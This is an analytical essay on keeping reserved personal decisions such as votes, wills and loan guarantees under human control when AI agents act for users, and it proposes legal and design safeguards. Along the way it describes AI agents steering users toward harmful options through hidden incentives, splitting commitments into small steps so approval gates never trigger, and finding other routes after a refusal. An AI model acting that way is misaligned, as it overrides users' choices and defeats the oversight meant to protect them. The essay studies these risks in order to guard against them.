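*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a model with a thousand times the computing power would be about 4.8 points more persuasive.

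These experiments measured changes in stated opinions, few of which would change a vote. Nature Asia adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in real campaigns is unclear. The experiments tested short conversations, whereas a personal agent has years to influence its user, who may not be on her guard. But she might also learn to discount its opinions.

Users may not notice when an agent's advice is against their interests. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants talked with agents that had hidden incentives to promote harmful options. These participants came to rate the harmful options higher and the best options lower, yet they found the agents about as sound and informative as other participants found a neutral agent.

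As a safeguard, an agent could argue for one side of a reserved decision only if the user asks, and then give the other side too. Auditors could test an agent's honesty by giving it thousands of invented users who differ only in which choice would profit the company, and counting how often it recommends each choice. A waiting period between the last conversation and the decision would also help, though the voter experiments suggest some of the influence would remain.

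### Instructions given years earlier

Suppose the woman told her agent at 30 to guarantee any loan her brother needed, up to $200,000. When she is 42 and barely speaks to him, he asks the bank for a loan, and the agent signs the guarantee. The agent can claim to be carrying out her decision because she chose the person and the limit herself, but she made that decision twelve years earlier.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) criticises AI systems that treat a scientist's rating of a research idea as permanent, because those ratings change. A person's views about a brother seem at least as likely to change. Even a small yearly chance of change adds up. If we assume that an instruction has a 5% chance each year of no longer matching what the user wants, and that it never matches again once it has stopped, the chance that it still matches after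 ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

According to MIT IDE, Michael Schrage objects more broadly that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted in the past can keep her from changing. This matters most for choices meant to shape who she becomes.

The law puts time limits on some personal decisions. In England and Wales, a couple who give notice of marriage must normally marry within twelve months or give notice again. Voters in Great Britain must renew a long-term postal vote at least every three years. A user's standing instructions to an agent could expire in the same way. While the user can still answer, the agent should ask her again when the reserved decision arises, and use older instructions only when she cannot, as doctors do with an advance directive. It should ask the question afresh, because an offer to renew her previous answer encourages her to agree again without thinking.

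### Small steps

An agent that must ask before making a large commitment may never have to ask if it makes the commitment in small parts. Under the cost rule for approval gates, the agent asks only when the expected loss from acting exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose an interruption costs her $2, each gift has a 5% chance of being one she would not want, and she cannot recover the money. A single gift of $10,000 has an expected loss of $500, so the agent asks. If it instead makes 400 gifts of $25, each has an expected loss of $1.25, so it never asks, although the total expected loss is still $500.

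American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. An agent could also guard against split payments by keeping a running total for each recipient and asking the user when the total passes the limit.

Totals do not help with a change of career. A better rule is for the agent to ask before the first step that makes sense only if the user has already decided. For the woman choosing between music and accounting, an agent might book an open day, request a reference, pay a $60 application fee, accept a place before the deadline and decline the accounting job. Only the first three steps leave her free to choose, so the agent should ask her before accepting the place.

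This can happen without the agent intending it, because agents normally work by dividing a goal into small tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of 73 experienced users, found that they thought the most serious failures of delegation were also the hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure found it easier to notice, but few people make the same life-changing decision often enough to learn from experience. An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach its goal, as one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* described, so a refusal should cover the result as well as the particular step.

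### A different document with the same effect

Reserving wills for the testator does little good if the agent can use another document to decide who inherits. Many Americans, for example, use a revocable living trust. The owner transfers property to the trust, often with herself as trustee, keeps the right to take it back, and names the people who will receive it when she dies. The property then passes outside her will, and most states do not require the two witnesses for a trust that they require for a will. Many American banks also offer a simpler form that names who will receive an account when its owner dies.

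Suppose the woman with $100,000 in savings has properly signed a will that leaves the money to her niece. While organizing her accounts, her agent fills in the bank's form and names her brother as beneficiary. When she dies, the bank pays the brother, and the will has no effect on that money. The agent has redirected a fifth of her $500,000 estate without changing the will.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act partly closes this gap by requiring human agents to have express permission to create a trust or change a beneficiary. Florida goes further with revocable trusts. If a Florida resident creates one, the parts that dispose of property after her death are invalid unless she signs the trust with the formalities required for a will.

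Florida's approach suggests defining a reservation by its effect. A rule about "who receives my property when I die" would cover wills, trusts and bank forms. A rule about "whose debts I must pay" would cover both a guarantee and a joint loan that puts the woman under the same obligation. But such rules also cover routine acts. For example, a joint account that a couple opens to pay the electricity bill may also determine who gets the balance when one of them dies.

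### Lending the agent a credential

Some users will want to evade the reservation themselves. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had run it with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A user with the same attitude to reserved decisions might give her agent the PIN for her electronic signature, or hold the phone up to her face whenever the agent asked. The bank's presence checks would not detect either.

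A short list of reserved decisions gives people less reason to cheat, since hardly anyone would share a PIN to avoid one half-hour meeting in ten years. How severely the law should treat people who still cheat depends on whom the reservation protects. A voter who lets an agent complete her ballot weakens a protection for other voters, so a penalty is reasonable. A woman who lets her agent sign a guarantee mainly risks her own house, so punishing her would add to the harm. It would be better to make the guarantee ineffective without an interview.

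In both cases, it is better to regulate companies than users. A rule that forbids companies to request or store credentials for reserved decisions would affect all their users at once, though it would not stop someone from running an open-weight model at home.

### Undue influence

Long before AI, courts dealt with people who signed willingly because somebody else had too much influence over them. The doctrine of undue influence lets a court set aside a gift or contract in such cases. In English law, the person challenging it can prove improper pressure directly, but that is difficult when the pressure took place in private, so courts sometimes presume undue influence.

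The presumption arises only if the person placed trust and confidence in someone and the transaction calls for an explanation, such as a gift too large for ordinary affection to explain. The law assumes this trust in some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, and requires evidence of it in others. The other side must then show that the person acted freely and understood what she was doing. The usual evidence is independent advice, although advice she was in no position to act on may not be enough.

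In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), an elderly man had given nearly £300,000, more than 90% of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who looked after him. Nobody had advised him about the consequences. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside and held that the result would be the same even if the neighbour had done nothing wrong. That principle could matter for AI, since a user could rarely prove that a company meant its agent to influence her.

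Suppose a user has relied on her agent for eight years and then gives $50,000 to the company that runs it. In a suit to recover the money, the company would be the defendant because software owns nothing. The court would first have to decide whether trusting the agent amounts to trusting the company. It should probably decide that it does, since the company controls the agent and receives the money. A gift this large calls for an explanation, and the company could defend the gift by showing that an independent lawyer had advised her. Advice from another of the company's agents should not count.

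The presumption works less well when the company gains little from each user. If the agent moves her $100,000 of savings into the company's own fund, which charges 1.5% a year instead of 0.2%, she pays about $1,300 more in the first year. People choose expensive funds all the time, so her choice would hardly call for an explanation. Across a million similar users, the company would collect an extra $1.3 billion a year. A duty of loyalty like the one in Senator Warner's draft, enforced by a regulator, would address that kind of bias better.

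English courts do not apply the presumption of undue influence to wills, so a challenger has to prove that someone overpowered the testator's wishes. California is stricter when a will or trust makes a gift to the person who drafted it. The law presumes undue influence and does not let the drafter rebut it, with exceptions for small gifts and close relatives. The gift can also be valid if an independent lawyer counsels the donor and certifies that she was acting freely. If a company's agent drafted a will that left something to the company, the company would arguably count as the drafter.

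In the experiment with the analysts, a coin flip determined what the agent favoured, so nobody profited from its influence. The presumption applies only if someone the user trusted has gained, so it is of little use against an agent with arbitrary leanings.

### A test of real approval

AI companies have a similar problem with their staff. They may require a human to approve the release of a new model, for example, but the human may simply accept what the company's agents propose. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies insert flawed proposals among the real ones and report the percentage that staff reject. If a company inserts 50 and its staff reject 20, it would report 40%.

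The idea has precedents. Airport security staff in the United States see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiner already knows. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so test scores probably overstate how well people do otherwise. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind, though the participants were paid testers and no lasting decision depended on them.

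A fair score must also count the sound proposals that people reject, because someone who rejects half of all proposals at random will catch about half of the flawed ones without reading any. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the flawed proposals and 10% of the sound ones is telling them apart.

Several things would have to change for a private user. First, there would be fewer tests, because most people make only a handful of reserved decisions in a lifetime. If a user rejects all three flawed proposals in three tests, her true rate of missing them could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 tests without a miss. It therefore makes more sense to test thousands of consenting users once or twice each and publish a score for the agent. An independent tester should do this, since the company would like high scores.

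Flaws are also harder to define here. A proposal to release an unsafe model is wrong whoever reads it, but the tester can't say that a woman should leave her house to her partner rather than her brother. The tester can insert factual errors, such as a guarantee for $300,000 when she agreed to $200,000, or a will that names the wrong niece. Catching these errors shows that she read the document, but not that she decided for herself who should get the house.

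Testing users with false proposals could also do harm. A false proposal about a user's own cancer treatment would be cruel even if nobody acted on it, so medical tests should use invented patients. Users would have to agree to the tests in advance, and anything they approved during a test must not take effect.

A company can retrain an employee who approves everything, or give the job to someone else. But nobody should take away a private user's right to decide because she failed a test, since the law lets capable adults make unwise decisions. A low score should instead count against the agent's design, and could be a reason to require an interview before its users' approvals take effect.

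### Reliance and abdication

People relied on advisers long before AI agents existed, and most did not check the advice. Patients follow a surgeon's recommendation, clients sign a lawyer's standard will, and voters copy a better-informed friend. If these are still the person's own decisions, decisions made on an agent's advice can be too. Good advice also improves decisions. According to 凤凰网, in the experiment with the analysts, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. An analyst who refused to use AI would have been more independent but probably wrong more often.

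How often people overrule an adviser is a poor measure of whether they have handed over their decisions, because a good adviser rarely needs overruling. How closely they watch the adviser also matters little. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. The experienced users seem to have learned when to pay attention, as people do with an accountant they trust.

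In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) sets himself a more useful standard, which is that before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change if he chose differently. The first explanation is too easy for this purpose, since 77% of the analysts could repeat their agent's arguments. The second is harder because it requires thinking about an answer the agent did not recommend.

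A user relies on an agent for a reserved decision if she knows what she is agreeing to and can name conditions under which she would have refused. She abdicates the decision if she would have approved anything the agent proposed. The line between the two is blurry, and many people would fail this test with their human lawyers. But different lawyers give different advice, whereas one model may give millions of people advice with the same bias, so widespread abdication to AI would do more damage.

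The solicitor can use this distinction without knowing anything about the agent, by asking the woman what would have made her refuse to guarantee the loan. She might say she would have refused if her brother had still been gambling, and that she has seen his bank statements. If she can think of nothing, the solicitor has good reason to send her home for a week before she signs.
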